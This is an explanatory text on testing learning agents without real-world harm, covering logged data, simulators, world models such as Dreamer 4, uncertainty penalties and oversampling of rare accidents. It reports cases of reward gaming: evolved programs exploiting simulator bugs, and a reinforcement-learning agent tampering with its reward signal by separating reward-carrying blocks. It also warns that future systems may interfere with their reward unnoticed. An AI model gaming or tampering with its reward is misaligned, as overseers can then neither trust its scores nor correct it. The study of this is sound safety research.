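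Even a car twice as safe as a human driver would probably fail this test, with only a 22% chance of passing. A car exactly as safe as a human driver would cause three deaths on average over the required distance, so its chance of covering it without a death is 5%. To have an 80% chance, a car would have to be about 13 times as safe as a human driver. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, instead of only bounding it, requires observing about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or some 400 years for the same fleet. Simulated tests that concentrate on dangerous situations can reduce the driving needed.

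People have driven trillions of miles, but that data shows how often human drivers crash, not how often a new policy would. Reweighting the data for a new policy multiplies together, for every step, the ratio of the policy's probability of taking the recorded action to the human driver's. The resulting estimate becomes unreliable even for short drives. At ten decisions a second, a minute of driving has 600 steps. If the squared ratio averages only 1.01 per step, the squared weight for the whole minute averages about 390.

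### Which risks a log can bound

A log can bound the risk of a policy that makes only a few decisions and mostly does what the staff already did, if the log also records their reasons. If the hospital had given 3,000 infusions at the medium rate without serious harm, and had recorded why it chose that rate each time, it could be 95% confident that the rate of serious harm for similar patients was below 0.1%. But Gottesman and colleagues warn that a policy may stop working at a different hospital, or at the same one a year later if standards of care change.

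Machine-generated logs have an advantage here. If an old controller moved the robot arm, engineers can record every input it used and look up the probability of each action, so no unrecorded information influenced its choices. But a controller that always makes the same choice in the same state provides no evidence about what other actions would do. Engineers can solve this by having it choose at random, with known probabilities, among actions they already consider safe. Importance sampling then works well for short tasks.

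In practice, logged data can't bound the risk of rare catastrophes over long episodes. Bounding a risk at one in a million takes three million failure-free trials of the policy itself. If each logged 100-step episode counts for 1/13,800 of a trial, as in the pump example, the hospital would need about 41 billion logged episodes. No number of episodes is enough if the catastrophe follows only from an action nobody has taken.

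The hospital can still use knowledge from outside the log. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022), a safety assessment of the AI Clinician, defined four clinical hazards in sepsis treatment. Checking a policy's recommendations against such a list doesn't require estimating what would have happened to any patient, so it avoids both the shortage of data and the hidden reasons. But the list can only include hazards that somebody already knows about.

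## Training in simulation and the gap between simulator and world

A hospital's log doesn't show what would happen at an infusion rate that nobody used. A simulator predicts a result for any action, and an agent can try the action there a million times without hurting anyone. Premise 2 of the argument for learning away from the world (no dangerous action reaches the world during training) is therefore about as secure as it can be. Premise 3, that what the agent learns about danger is true of the world, depends on whether the simulator's predictions are correct.

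### What a simulator computes

A simulator is a program that takes a state and an action and returns the next state, together with what the agent's sensors would register. The survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, treats it as an approximation of the real transition rule T_real(s′|s, a) and of the real sensors. Engineers can obtain one in two ways:

- **A hand-built physics engine.** Programmers write down equations for motion, contact and friction, and the computer solves them in small time steps. MuJoCo and NVIDIA's Isaac Sim are widely used examples.
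- **A learned world model.** A neural network trains on recordings until it can predict what follows each action. Nobody writes any equations, so everything in the model comes from the data and from the way the network extrapolates.

A physics engine can calculate what happens when a robot arm drops a crate, even if no such drop has ever been recorded, because the law of gravity still applies. But its predictions can be wrong where programmers simplified the physics or left something out. Aljalbout and colleagues list many such gaps. Most engines treat robot parts as perfectly rigid. They rarely model batteries, although a drop in voltage weakens the motors. Simulated people usually follow fixed patterns of movement with a few basic reactions. A real robot may also have a safety measure, such as a "virtual wall", that overrides its commands, and a policy trained without one may not cope with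 it.

The reality gap is the difference between the simulated environment and the real one. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish it from the performance gap, |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|, the difference between a policy's expected reward in the simulator and in the world. They measure the physical part of the reality gap as the average difference between the simulated and real dynamics, T_sim and T_real, over the states and actions that occur in the real world. Dangerous situations are usually rare, so the simulator's errors in them barely affect this average.

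The criteria for success can also differ between the simulator and the real world. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a simulator that counts a part as inserted once it reaches the right depth, even though the part would not hold in a real fixture.

### Calibration, randomisation and adaptation

Suppose a factory uses a simulator to train a cart that carries parts between benches at 2 metres a second and has to stop for people. If the wheels slide during braking, the stopping distance is v²/(2μg), where v is the speed, μ is the coefficient of friction between the wheels and the floor, and g is 9.81 m/s². With μ = 0.5 in the simulator, the cart stops in 0.41 metres, so the policy may learn to brake half a metre from a person. If the real floor has μ = 0.3, the cart needs 0.68 metres and is still moving at about 1 metre a second when it reaches the person.

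Engineers can reduce the gap by calibrating the simulator, a process called system identification. They send the same commands to the real machine and the simulated one and adjust the simulator's parameters until the results match. For the cart, one braking test on an empty floor would give μ = 0.3. Sometimes no parameter setting fits because the simulator's equations are wrong. Engineers can then train a neural network to predict the remaining error and use its predictions to correct the simulator, as one group did for the aerodynamic forces on fast drones.

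Aljalbout and colleagues describe a simple check called the offline replay error. Engineers replay a recorded sequence of real actions in the simulator and average the squared distance between the simulated and recorded states. This adds no risk, but it tests the simulator only on the recorded actions. If every recorded stop happened on a dry floor, a low replay error is no evidence that the simulator is accurate for stops on an oily floor.

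Domain randomisation makes the policy less dependent on exact calibration. Engineers train it across many randomly varied versions of the simulator, looking for the policy that achieves

max_π E_{ξ∼p}[ J_ξ(π) ]

where ξ is one setting of the simulator's parameters, p is the distribution from which the engineers draw those settings, and J_ξ(π) is the expected reward of π under that setting. They can vary masses, delays, lighting and sensor noise as well as friction. If μ ranges from 0.2 to 0.7, the cart needs up to 1.02 metres to stop. A policy that brakes at 1.1 metres is safe on every floor in that range, including the real one, but it also brakes early on good floors, where it doesn't need to.

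Some policies adapt to physical conditions instead of following one cautious rule. Rapid motor adaptation uses simulation, where the exact friction is available, to train a network to summarise the physical conditions and a policy to use that summary. On the real machine, the policy uses an estimate of these conditions to adjust its actions. An adaptive cart could detect that it was slipping and brake earlier next time. But it would reach the first oil patch without warning, and any catastrophe there would happen before it had adapted. Other methods continue training on data from the real robot, so part of the learning happens in the world and premise 2 no longer covers all of it.

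Engineers can also reduce the effect of the simulator's errors. Aljalbout and colleagues suggest limiting a robot to slow, gentle movements at first. At 1 metre a second, the cart stops in 0.17 metres on the real floor, a quarter of the distance it needs at full speed. The same mistake about friction therefore causes a quarter of the error in stopping distance.

### One floor in a thousand

Now suppose that one simulated floor in 1,000 is covered in oil, with μ = 0.05. A cart travelling at 2 metres a second needs 4.1 metres to stop on that floor. A fast policy drives at that speed and starts braking 1.1 metres from a person. It scores 100 points per shift on the other 999 floors, but on the oily floor it hits somebody and scores −10,000. A careful policy drives at half the speed and can stop in time on every floor. It scores 85 points per shift on all of them, because loading takes up most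 of a shift.

| Policy | Average over all floors | Average over the worst 1% | Worst floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 89.9 | −910 | −10,000 |
| Careful | 85 | 85 | 85 |

Domain randomisation as written above selects the fast policy, because the single disaster lowers its average by only 10 points. A penalty above 14,900 would reverse the choice, but only if training includes the oily floor. The chance that 1,000 random draws all miss the oily floor is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%.

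A limit on the average safety cost can fail in the same way, since one injury per shift on the oily floor and none elsewhere averages only 0.001 per shift.

The 1 in 1,000 reflects how the engineers spread their draws, so it isn't the risk to a worker. A real factory has one particular floor, and if that floor is oily, the fast policy fails there on every shift.

A worst-case objective replaces the average with a minimum:

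max_π min_{ξ∈Ξ} J_ξ(π)

where Ξ is the set of settings that the engineers want the policy to survive. This selects the careful policy. So does a compromise that averages over only the worst 1% of draws. Both require somebody to find the bad draws. One approach that Aljalbout and colleagues describe, robust adversarial reinforcement learning, trains a second agent to push the first one off balance.

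The result also depends heavily on Ξ. The best policy may be never to move if Ξ includes a frictionless floor, and the guarantee doesn't cover oil if Ξ leaves it out. No objective can protect against something the simulator can't represent. If every simulated person walks along a marked path, none of these methods will prepare the cart for someone stepping backwards out of a doorway.

### How far a 1% error can spread

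The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, bounds how far a policy's value in a simulator can be from its value in the real world when the simulator is nearly right everywhere. It measures the simulator's error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

Suppose that for every state and action, the simulator's distribution over next states is within a distance d of the real one. Rewards are known and lie between 0 and 1, and the discount factor is γ. Run the same policy in both places from the same starting state:

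1. After one step, the simulator and the world agree on where at least 1 − d of the probability goes.
2. After t steps, they still agree on at least (1 − d)^t of it. The share that may have gone to different states is at most 1 − (1 − d)^t, which is no more than td.
3. That share can change the expected reward at step t by at most td, and discounting multiplies this by γ^t.
4. Adding up all steps gives a maximum error in value of d × Σ tγ^t = γd/(1 − γ)².

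With γ = 0.99 and d = 0.01, the bound is 0.99 × 0.01/0.0001 = 99, while the highest possible value is 1/(1 − γ) = 100. So even if a simulator is at most 1% wrong at each step, the bound barely limits the error in its estimate of a policy's long-run value.

The real worst case is somewhat better. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the classic argument keeps adding 1% of misplaced probability at every step, until it has misplaced more than all of it. Keeping (1 − d)^t in step 2 instead of replacing it gives

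1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − d)) = 100 − 50.3 = 49.7

The paper also uses a two-state example to prove that this bound cannot be improved. In the cart version, the simulated cart earns 1 point per step forever, while the real one has a 1% chance at each step of breaking down for good. The simulator predicts a value of 100, but the true value is 50.3.

That is the error for one fixed policy. Training uses the simulator to choose between policies, and the simulator can overestimate the chosen policy's value and underestimate the best one's. Lobel and Parr therefore double the bound for the loss relative to the best policy, which gives 99.5 out of 100 and again supports the bleak conclusion. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) infers from their result that progress has to come from changing how simulators are learned, because no tighter analysis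 is available.

The requirement is even harder to meet for catastrophes. A policy that never causes one in the simulator can still cause one in the world within T steps with probability as high as 1 − (1 − d)^T, or roughly Td. To keep this below one in a million over 1,000 steps, d would have to be about one in a billion. Nobody could confirm that by experiment, because ruling out even one unmodelled event at that rate takes about three billion trials in which it never occurs.

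These are worst cases, in which every error does harm and nothing corrects it. Errors in places the policy never visits do no damage, and a cart that drifts to the left can steer back. But *Physical AI* warns that gaps of any kind grow when a policy acts on the results of its own actions. Aljalbout and colleagues think a simulator can't copy the world exactly and doesn't need to, as long as the policy tolerates the differences. They cite research in which a model that was most accurate near high-reward behaviour led to better control than one that was equally accurate everywhere. That makes sense for performance but is worrying for safety, because states close to a disaster tend to have low reward, and the agent needs correct predictions about those states to know to avoid them.

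### Faults that training finds

Training in a simulator keeps whatever scores well, so it favours behaviour that the simulator overrates, just as choosing the highest estimate favoured overrated pump settings. The simulator's errors therefore tend to overstate the trained policy's performance, rather than overstating it in some places and understating it in others as random errors would.

If a bug gives extra reward for one motion in ten million, an engineer who checks 10,000 random motions has a 0.1% chance of finding it. Even a policy that moved at random would make that motion about 100 times in a billion training steps, and each time the algorithm would make the motion more likely.

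*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of programs exploiting flaws in simulators. These programs evolve designs by repeatedly varying them and keeping the ones with the highest scores. This differs from reinforcement learning, but the pressure towards high scores is the same. In 1997, Robert Feldt was evolving software to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. They created a force so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory and became zero. The simulator therefore recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot and gave the landing a perfect score.

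Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could swim. His simulator calculated motion in steps, using a simple method that became inaccurate for fast movements. Some creatures twitched small body parts so quickly that these errors built up and propelled them through the water. Nick Cheney and others evolved soft robots in a simulator that used coarser time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have so few cells that they could sink into the ground between steps, and the simulator pushed them out hard enough to move them along.

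Lehman and colleagues chose the stories from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so the stories don't show how common such faults are. But the problem persists in robotics. *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026) notes that navigation policies can learn shortcuts through space that no robot could cross. It also cites a finding that a less detailed simulator can produce policies that work better in the real world, perhaps because it contains fewer false details to exploit.

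The aircraft case is the most troubling of these for safety because the most violent landing got the best score. Feldt became suspicious only because the results were too good too early. A fault that improved the score only slightly might have gone unnoticed. Running the finished policy in a second simulator with different code would catch many such faults, but not those caused by simplifications that both simulators share.

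Simulators can also miss solutions that work in the real world. Barrington cites a circuit that Bird and Layzell evolved in 2002 as one that nobody could have discovered in simulation. Evolution in physical hardware can use any effect present in the room, including those that no programmer would think to model. Missing such a solution usually worsens performance without endangering anyone. But if a safe method performs worse in the simulator than in reality, training may favor a more dangerous one.

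### Policies that crossed the gap

Despite these problems, many policies trained in simulation have worked on real machines. In work published in 2018 and 2019, OpenAI trained a robot hand to manipulate objects. The later version used automatic domain randomisation, which widens the range of simulated conditions as the policy improves. In 2022, Degrave and colleagues used a policy trained in simulation to control the plasma in a tokamak, an experimental fusion reactor. In 2023, a drone developed by Kaufmann and colleagues beat human champions in races.

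By 2025, simulators could run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors. In a survey that year, Aljalbout and colleagues credited this with making four-legged robots very reliable on difficult terrain and, more recently, with progress on two-legged ones. Researchers have also transferred policies for assembling parts and coordinating two arms from simulation to real robots. Soft materials, contact between objects and realistic camera images remain difficult to simulate.

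This is good evidence that the worst case of the simulation lemma is not typical, but weaker evidence about catastrophes. The usual measure is the success rate, and Aljalbout and colleagues caution that two policies with the same rate can differ greatly in robustness and that some of their failures may be critical. Because a racing drone's crash means only the loss of the drone, nobody needed to show that it would crash less than once in a million flights.

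Another common measure is the correlation between policies' scores in simulation and in reality. Suppose five policies succeed in 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 100% of simulated trials, and at half those rates in reality. The correlation is 1 and the simulator ranks the policies correctly, but the policy that never failed in simulation fails in half of its real trials.

### Dreamer 4 and training inside recordings

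Some tasks have no usable equations to build a simulator from, or would take too long to program. A world model learned from recordings can replace the simulator if enough recordings exist. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) used this approach for the video game Minecraft with an agent called Dreamer 4. The goal was for the agent to obtain diamonds without playing the game during training. Obtaining diamonds takes experienced human players about 20 minutes and some 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The motivation was partly safety, since letting a half-trained robot act in the physical world is often dangerous.

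The data were 2,541 hours of recorded play by paid contractors. Training had three phases:

1. A network with two billion parameters learned to predict the next video frames from the previous ones and the player's actions.
2. The same network learned to imitate the contractors' actions and to predict when they would complete a task, such as crafting a tool.
3. The policy practised inside the network. The network generated imagined video in response to the policy's actions and also supplied the rewards, and reinforcement learning adjusted the policy.

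Hafner and colleagues then tested the agent in 1,000 hour-long episodes of the real game. It obtained diamonds in 0.7% of them, which no earlier agent had done without playing the real game during training. It made an iron pickaxe, one of the last steps before diamonds, in 29% of episodes. An agent that only imitated the contractors, but started from a large pretrained vision-language model, made one in 11%. So practice inside a learned model can improve on the recorded behaviour, although the success rate for diamonds was still very low.

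A person tested the world model directly by playing inside it and trying to complete 16 tasks, such as building a wall or rowing a boat. The person completed 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier model tested. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview whose later editions cover Dreamer 4, attributes the success to a more powerful model and more varied data, with slower simulation as the trade-off.

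A model like this has the same gaps as its recordings. When Hafner and colleagues left out all video of the Nether, an underworld full of lava, the model generated poor images of it. After they added the video without any record of the players' actions, the model predicted the effects of actions there with roughly 80% of the accuracy gained by training on every action. General knowledge of the game carried over to the Nether, but only once the training data included video of it.

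The choice of recordings can also make the world model predict success too often. For the imitation phase, Hafner and colleagues selected recordings in which players completed a task. Training the world model's predictions on these as well would have caused this bias, because failed attempts were missing, so the researchers trained them only on the unselected half of the data. Logs that operators cut short before an accident have the same bias, but there is no unselected half to use instead.

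The model's memory is also limited to 9.6 seconds, so a hazard that has been out of view for longer may no longer exist when the agent turns round. Hafner and colleagues acknowledge that the model is far from a full copy of the game. They also trained a version on robot videos, and people could steer the simulated robot to pick up objects and flip a bowl. However, the researchers did not put a policy trained in this version on a real robot.

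The argument about two worlds with the same log still applies. If the records contain no high-rate infusions, a world model trained on them is the same whether the high rate is harmless or lethal. The policy can now practise the high rate a million times, but every outcome is the network's guess.

### Penalising what the model does not know

Dreamer 4 limits this problem by penalising its policy for moving far from the contractors' behaviour. MOPO, an earlier method by Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, lets the policy leave the recorded behaviour but charges it for relying on doubtful predictions. The policy trains inside a learned model on a reduced reward

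r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

where u(s, a) estimates how wrong the model may be about the result of action a in state s.

The justification resembles the simulation lemma. Yu and colleagues show that the difference between a policy's value in the model and in the world equals a sum of one-step errors, weighted by how often the policy reaches each state and action in the model. If u is always at least the true one-step error and λ is large enough, subtracting λu makes the policy's value in the model a lower bound on its real value. The bound for pessimistic methods then applies, so the trained policy falls short of any other policy by at most twice that policy's total penalty.

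In theory, λ has to be γ/(1 − γ) times the largest possible reward. With γ = 0.99 and a maximum reward of 1, λ is 99, so a possible error of 0.01 at one step reduces the reward there by 0.99, nearly the most the agent could get. A penalty that severe would rule out most useful behaviour, so in practice engineers choose a smaller λ by trial and error.

Yu and colleagues also cannot calculate the true error, so MOPO uses a substitute. It trains several networks, each of which predicts the next state and a margin of uncertainty, and takes the largest margin as u. They admit that this has no theoretical guarantee. A related method, MOReL, ends the imagined episode when uncertainty passes a threshold, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as building a pessimistic version of the environment.

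MOPO scored higher than the same method without the penalty on 11 of 12 standard datasets for simulated robots. The exception was a dataset that included expert behaviour for the one-legged Hopper, where MOPO scored 24, the version without the penalty 56 and plain behaviour cloning 112. MOPO could also learn behaviour that was missing from the data. From recordings of a four-legged robot running straight ahead, it learned to run at an angle of 30 degrees and scored 2,531. Under the new reward, the best recorded episode scored 2,312 and the version without the penalty scored 14.

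*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts the idea to physical robots by combining a MOPO-style penalty with a world model designed for them.

The method's weak point is the uncertainty estimate u. Networks trained only on low and medium infusions may all miss the threshold at which breathing stops and still produce a low uncertainty estimate, so the penalty for a lethal infusion would be small. Yu and colleagues warn more generally that without reliable uncertainty estimates, a policy may behave unpredictably in situations it has not encountered. A stricter rule that penalised every action missing from the log would prevent the lethal infusion, but it would also have prevented the robot from learning to run at an angle.

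## Studying dangerous events inside a simulator

A factory cart in a simulator can hit workers without hurting anyone real, so simulation seems to offer a way to learn about catastrophes without causing one. This requires producing the dangerous event, which may be extremely rare, and recognising it as dangerous. The simulated outcome also has to match what would happen in the real world. Researchers have good methods for producing rare events and promising ones for labelling them, but there is much less evidence that the simulated outcomes are right.

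### Making rare accidents common

Suppose a worker steps out of a doorway in front of the cart once in 100,000 passes, and the cart hits the worker in 10% of those cases. The accident rate is then one in a million passes. Engineers need to observe about 30 accidents to measure this rate to within 30% with 90% confidence, so they would have to simulate about 30 million ordinary passes.

They can instead make a worker step out in half of the simulated passes and correct for this afterwards. Each of those passes gets a weight equal to the natural probability of a worker stepping out divided by the probability in the test, or 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002. Accidents now happen in 5% of all passes, so the estimated rate is 0.05 × 0.00002, which is again one in a million. But about 570 passes give the same precision as 30 million did.

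Engineers correct for this with importance sampling, as with the hospital records. But in a simulator they choose what to over-sample, so they can keep the accidents' weights small and similar.

Driving is harder to test this way because a crash can depend on several cars over many seconds. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, built simulated traffic from records of human driving and trained a neural network to interfere with it. Most of the time, the surrounding cars behave as human drivers do. At selected moments, the network makes one of them do something dangerous, such as cutting in front of the car under test. If P(x) is the probability of an episode x in natural traffic and q(x) is its probability with the interference, the estimated crash rate over n tests is

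(1/n) × Σ cᵢ × P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where cᵢ is 1 if episode i ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. The weights stay manageable even on long drives, because the ratio for a step is exactly 1 whenever the network leaves the traffic alone.

Training the network is difficult because nearly all driving is uneventful and contains no information about crashes. Feng and colleagues discarded the moments that could not lead to a crash within a second or so, and joined the remaining ones together. They first tried this on a simpler task, in which the network only had to cause as many crashes as possible. A network trained on all the data made no progress, while one trained on the 0.7% of time steps that remained learned to cause crashes. When the aim is to measure the crash rate, the network is instead rewarded for making the estimate less variable, so it gains little by causing crashes that would hardly ever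 happen in real traffic.

The table shows how many tests they needed to measure the crash rate to within 30%.

| Setting | Natural traffic | With interference | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | about 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | about 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | about 2,400 times |
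| Real car, highway test track | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 times |
| Real car, urban test track | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 times |

In the last two rows, a real car drove round a closed track while a computer added virtual traffic to what it sensed. The car's brakes and steering were real, but it could only crash into cars that did not exist. (The natural-traffic figures for the tracks have to be calculations, since nobody could put a real car through 25 million tests.)

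On the 400-metre highway, crashes were about 20,000 times as common with the interference as without it. To check the weighting, Feng and colleagues also simulated 234 million episodes of natural traffic. The weighted results matched those from natural traffic, both overall and for each type and severity of crash. An alternative version of the training produced more and more crashes but underestimated the crash rate, and without the natural simulation, engineers might have believed the lower figure.

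Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that the expected result is the same as in the simulated natural traffic. Their accuracy for real roads depends on how realistic that simulated traffic is. If workers actually step in front of the cart once in 10,000 passes, the real accident rate is ten times the estimate, and running more tests won't reveal the error. The guarantee also requires q(x) to be above zero for every natural episode that could end in a crash. An event that the simulator can't produce has a probability of zero with or without the interference, so both estimates leave it out. The simulations covered vehicle movements and road shape but left out factors such as weather, which Feng and colleagues suggest adding by collecting more driving data.

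Feng told Michigan Engineering (2023) that the approach could also help validate medical robots and aerospace systems. That seems plausible if there are good records of how often things go wrong. Without them, engineers could still generate dangerous events but could not weight them correctly.

### Asking people about behaviour that never happened

A simulator can easily count collisions, but many kinds of harm are hard to define in a program. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, proposed showing people imagined behaviour and asking them to judge it. Their method, ReQueST, works as follows:

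1. A neural network learns from recorded behaviour to predict what follows each action.
2. The algorithm searches this learned model for hypothetical episodes that would be informative to label.
3. A person labels each step of these episodes as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. A second set of networks, the reward model, learns to predict the labels. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the person is satisfied with its predictions.
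5. The finished agent acts in the real environment, using the learned model to plan and the reward model to score its plans.

In step 2, the algorithm searches for the episode τ with the highest J(τ) + λ ln p(τ), where J measures how informative the episode is, p is its probability under the learned model, and λ sets how realistic it has to be. Reddy and colleagues use four versions of J. The first favours episodes on which the reward networks' predictions differ, and the second favours episodes unlike those the person has already labelled. The third favours high predicted reward, to expose bad behaviour to which the reward model wrongly gives a high score. The fourth favours low predicted reward, which adds unsafe behaviour to the training data without anyone carrying it out.

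One test of ReQueST was a simple navigation task in a square with a trap in the upper right corner. During training the agent started in the lower left, far from the trap, but in the test it started in the upper right. ReQueST learned to classify every unsafe position correctly, and its agent never entered the trap. Methods that could only get feedback on positions the agent had visited never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

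This shows that an agent can learn about a danger it has never encountered, but the "user" in the experiment was a program that already had the trap's location. ReQueST transferred that information to the agent efficiently but did not discover anything new. Reddy and colleagues also set λ to zero for this task, so ReQueST could query the user about any point in the square, whether or not the agent could have reached it in training.

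Another gap was that the learned model came from random actions, which could themselves be unsafe. Reddy and colleagues suggested using safe demonstrations by experts instead. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried something close to this with human contractors in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. Their agent had a first-person view of a three-dimensional arena and had to collect three apples without falling off the edge.

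Twenty contractors spent eight hours each exploring the arena and were told to go everywhere and do everything except fall. A network learned from these 160 hours of play to predict the next images from the previous images and the chosen actions. Contractors then spent only another ten hours watching clips generated by the network and drawing a curve for each, high when the agent was close to an apple and as low as possible when it was too close to the edge. The finished agent simulated 128 random plans at a time, carried out the first half of the plan with the highest predicted reward, and then planned again.

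A standard reinforcement-learning agent learned to eat all three apples, but even in the best case it fell off more than 900 times before it learned not to. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls. Even a twentyfold reduction from 900 leaves about 45 falls, all of them mistakes by contractors collecting data. The ReQueST agent ate two apples on average and made very few errors in use, while an agent that moved at random ate one and fell off in about half of its episodes.

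The remaining falls happened during data collection, so premise 2 (no dangerous action reaches the world during training) failed there. On a real cliff, each fall would be a catastrophe. Rahtz and colleagues think more careful contractors could bring the number of falls close to zero.

They then removed every recording that contained a fall, retrained the learned model and collected new judgements. The resulting agent was about as safe as before. This is the best evidence in these experiments that an agent can learn to avoid a danger without anyone causing it. The contractors knew what lay beyond the edge and had instructions to give the lowest score as soon as the agent got too close to it, so the model never needed to show a fall.

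Some dangers cannot be approached gradually. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where there is almost no intermediate state between a safe grip and a broken cup. They suggest practising with plastic cups and hoping that the learned model generalises. They also acknowledge that the method depends on people recognising unsafe states, which they may be unable to do with future systems that interfere with their own reward in ways no human notices. A second set of experiments included a visible form of such interference. Two red blocks in the arena carried the reward signal to the agent, and the standard agent learned to push them apart for a permanently high reward instead of collecting apples. The contractors could see the blocks and mark contact with them as bad, and only agents trained with ReQueST could do the task.

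The count of training accidents also leaves out any falls that happened while Rahtz and colleagues were choosing the settings of their reward model. They ran agents in the "real" arena to see which settings worked best, and they admit that this would not be possible for a real-world task.

### Ranking policies and estimating their risk

Researchers could also check the finished agent by running it in a learned simulator and watching for accidents. Rahtz and colleagues had hoped to do this, but their simulator wasn't good enough. Apples appeared and disappeared, and long episodes sometimes turned into a jumble of colours.

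By 2025, video models were good enough to seriously try using them as robot simulators. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) adapted Veo 2, Google DeepMind's video generator, to a robot with two arms. The adapted model takes the current view from four cameras and a planned sequence of arm positions, and generates what the cameras would record next. A policy can therefore act inside the generated video, and people judge whether it succeeds.

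Choromanski and colleagues compared eight versions of a policy on five tasks, such as putting a snack bar into a lunch bag. They ran each version on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, both in generated video and on real robots. In further tests, they added unfamiliar objects, toys or coloured cloths to the scene, using an image editor for the simulator and real objects for the robots. In total, they ran more than 1,600 trials on real robots.

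The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately, and its predicted success rates rose and fell with the real ones but were too low. For the best policy, it also ranked the kinds of change correctly by difficulty, with unfamiliar objects the hardest, but again underestimated success.

The measure of ranking they used shows how far the order can be right while the rates are wrong. For each policy, they look at the other policies that the simulator places on the wrong side of it and take the largest real difference in success rate. They then average this over all policies, so a perfect ranking scores 0. Suppose three policies really succeed in 50%, 60% and 90% of trials, and the simulator predicts 30%, 25% and 60%. It has swapped the first two, whose real rates differ by 0.10, so the score is (0.10 + 0.10 + 0)/3, or about 0.07. Every prediction is at least 20 percentage points too low, but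 this has no effect on the score. (In the tests that ranked the kinds of change, the score was 0.06.)

A ranking is enough to choose the better of two policies, but deciding whether to use that policy at all requires knowing its absolute failure rate. A measure designed for success rates is also barely sensitive to rare harm. If one policy injures somebody in 1 trial out of 1,000 and another in 1 out of 100,000, a simulator that ranks them in the wrong order gets an error score below 0.001, which looks almost perfect.

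A simulator that underestimates a policy's success can still make the policy look safer than it is, because the simulated failures may be harmless and hide dangerous behavior. If a generated gripper stops short of a block, it also stops short of the hand beside it. Engineers could correct a steady error in success rates by running some real trials and measuring the difference. They can't do this for injuries too rare to appear in those trials, and 80 trials without an injury would still leave an injury rate of nearly 4% plausible.

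Choromanski and colleagues also used the simulator to look for unsafe behaviour. They generated scenes that contained a hazard and a request whose safety depended on what the robot did, and used a language model to filter out unsuitable scenes. In one scene, a person's hand lay near a red block, and the simulated robot touched the hand when told to grab the block quickly. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors inside. When the researchers set up these scenes with real props, the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways.

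This evidence is valuable because it compares predicted dangers with real ones without anyone getting hurt. However, it covers only scenes where the simulator predicted danger. To learn how many dangers the simulator misses, researchers would also have to recreate a good sample of the scenes where it predicted safe behaviour. The generated episodes also lasted only eight seconds, and the simulator struggled with contact between small objects. In one episode, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. An invented object can cause a false alarm, and the same kind of error might also remove a dangerous object from the scene.

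Self-driving cars need longer and more varied scenes. Waymo (2026), which operates driverless taxis, announced a world model based on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general model for generating interactive environments. Genie 3 learned from a huge collection of videos, and Waymo trained it further to produce camera images and the output of lidar, a sensor that measures distances with lasers. Engineers can describe a scene in words, move other road users, or change the route of a recorded drive. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded street with floating furniture, and an elephant on the road.

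Waymo's cars have driven nearly 200 million miles without a driver, but the company says the model lets it explore situations its fleet never directly observed. If no Waymo car has ever scanned an elephant, the model has to extrapolate from ordinary video to simulate both the lidar output for one and the way it reacts to the car. In its announcement, Waymo calls the results highly realistic but compares no simulated outcomes with real ones. It could make this comparison for common events. For example, it could hold back a set of real near misses, start the simulator a few seconds before each, and measure how often the simulated outcome matches the recorded one.

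Changing the route of a recorded drive is also difficult because the recording can't show how other drivers would have reacted. Waymo, for example, mentions simulating whether its car could safely have driven more confidently instead of yielding. The model then has to predict whether the other driver would have braked if the car had kept going, based on what it has learned about other drivers.

### A hazard nobody thought of

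Somebody had thought of all the dangers so far, so they don't test whether these methods can find dangers nobody has thought of. Suppose the factory cart detects people with a laser sensor, and the factory later gives its workers shiny aprons that deflect the beam. The cart then behaves as though nobody were there. No recording contains such an apron, and none of the engineers has considered its effect.

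Over-sampling doesn't help, because the simulated factory has no shiny aprons, however often workers step out. The engineers still get an accident rate of one in a million. In the real factory, the cart hits every worker who steps out instead of one in ten, so the rate is one in 100,000. The estimate's narrow margin of error doesn't reflect this difference.

Human judgement doesn't help either. A model trained on the factory's recordings is unlikely to generate a shiny apron. Even if it did, it would probably show the cart stopping, because the cart stopped for everyone in the recordings. The people watching would correctly label the clip as safe, and the agent would learn something false about danger (premise 3). Real trials would expose the problem immediately, but only if someone thought to test the cart with a dummy in a shiny apron.

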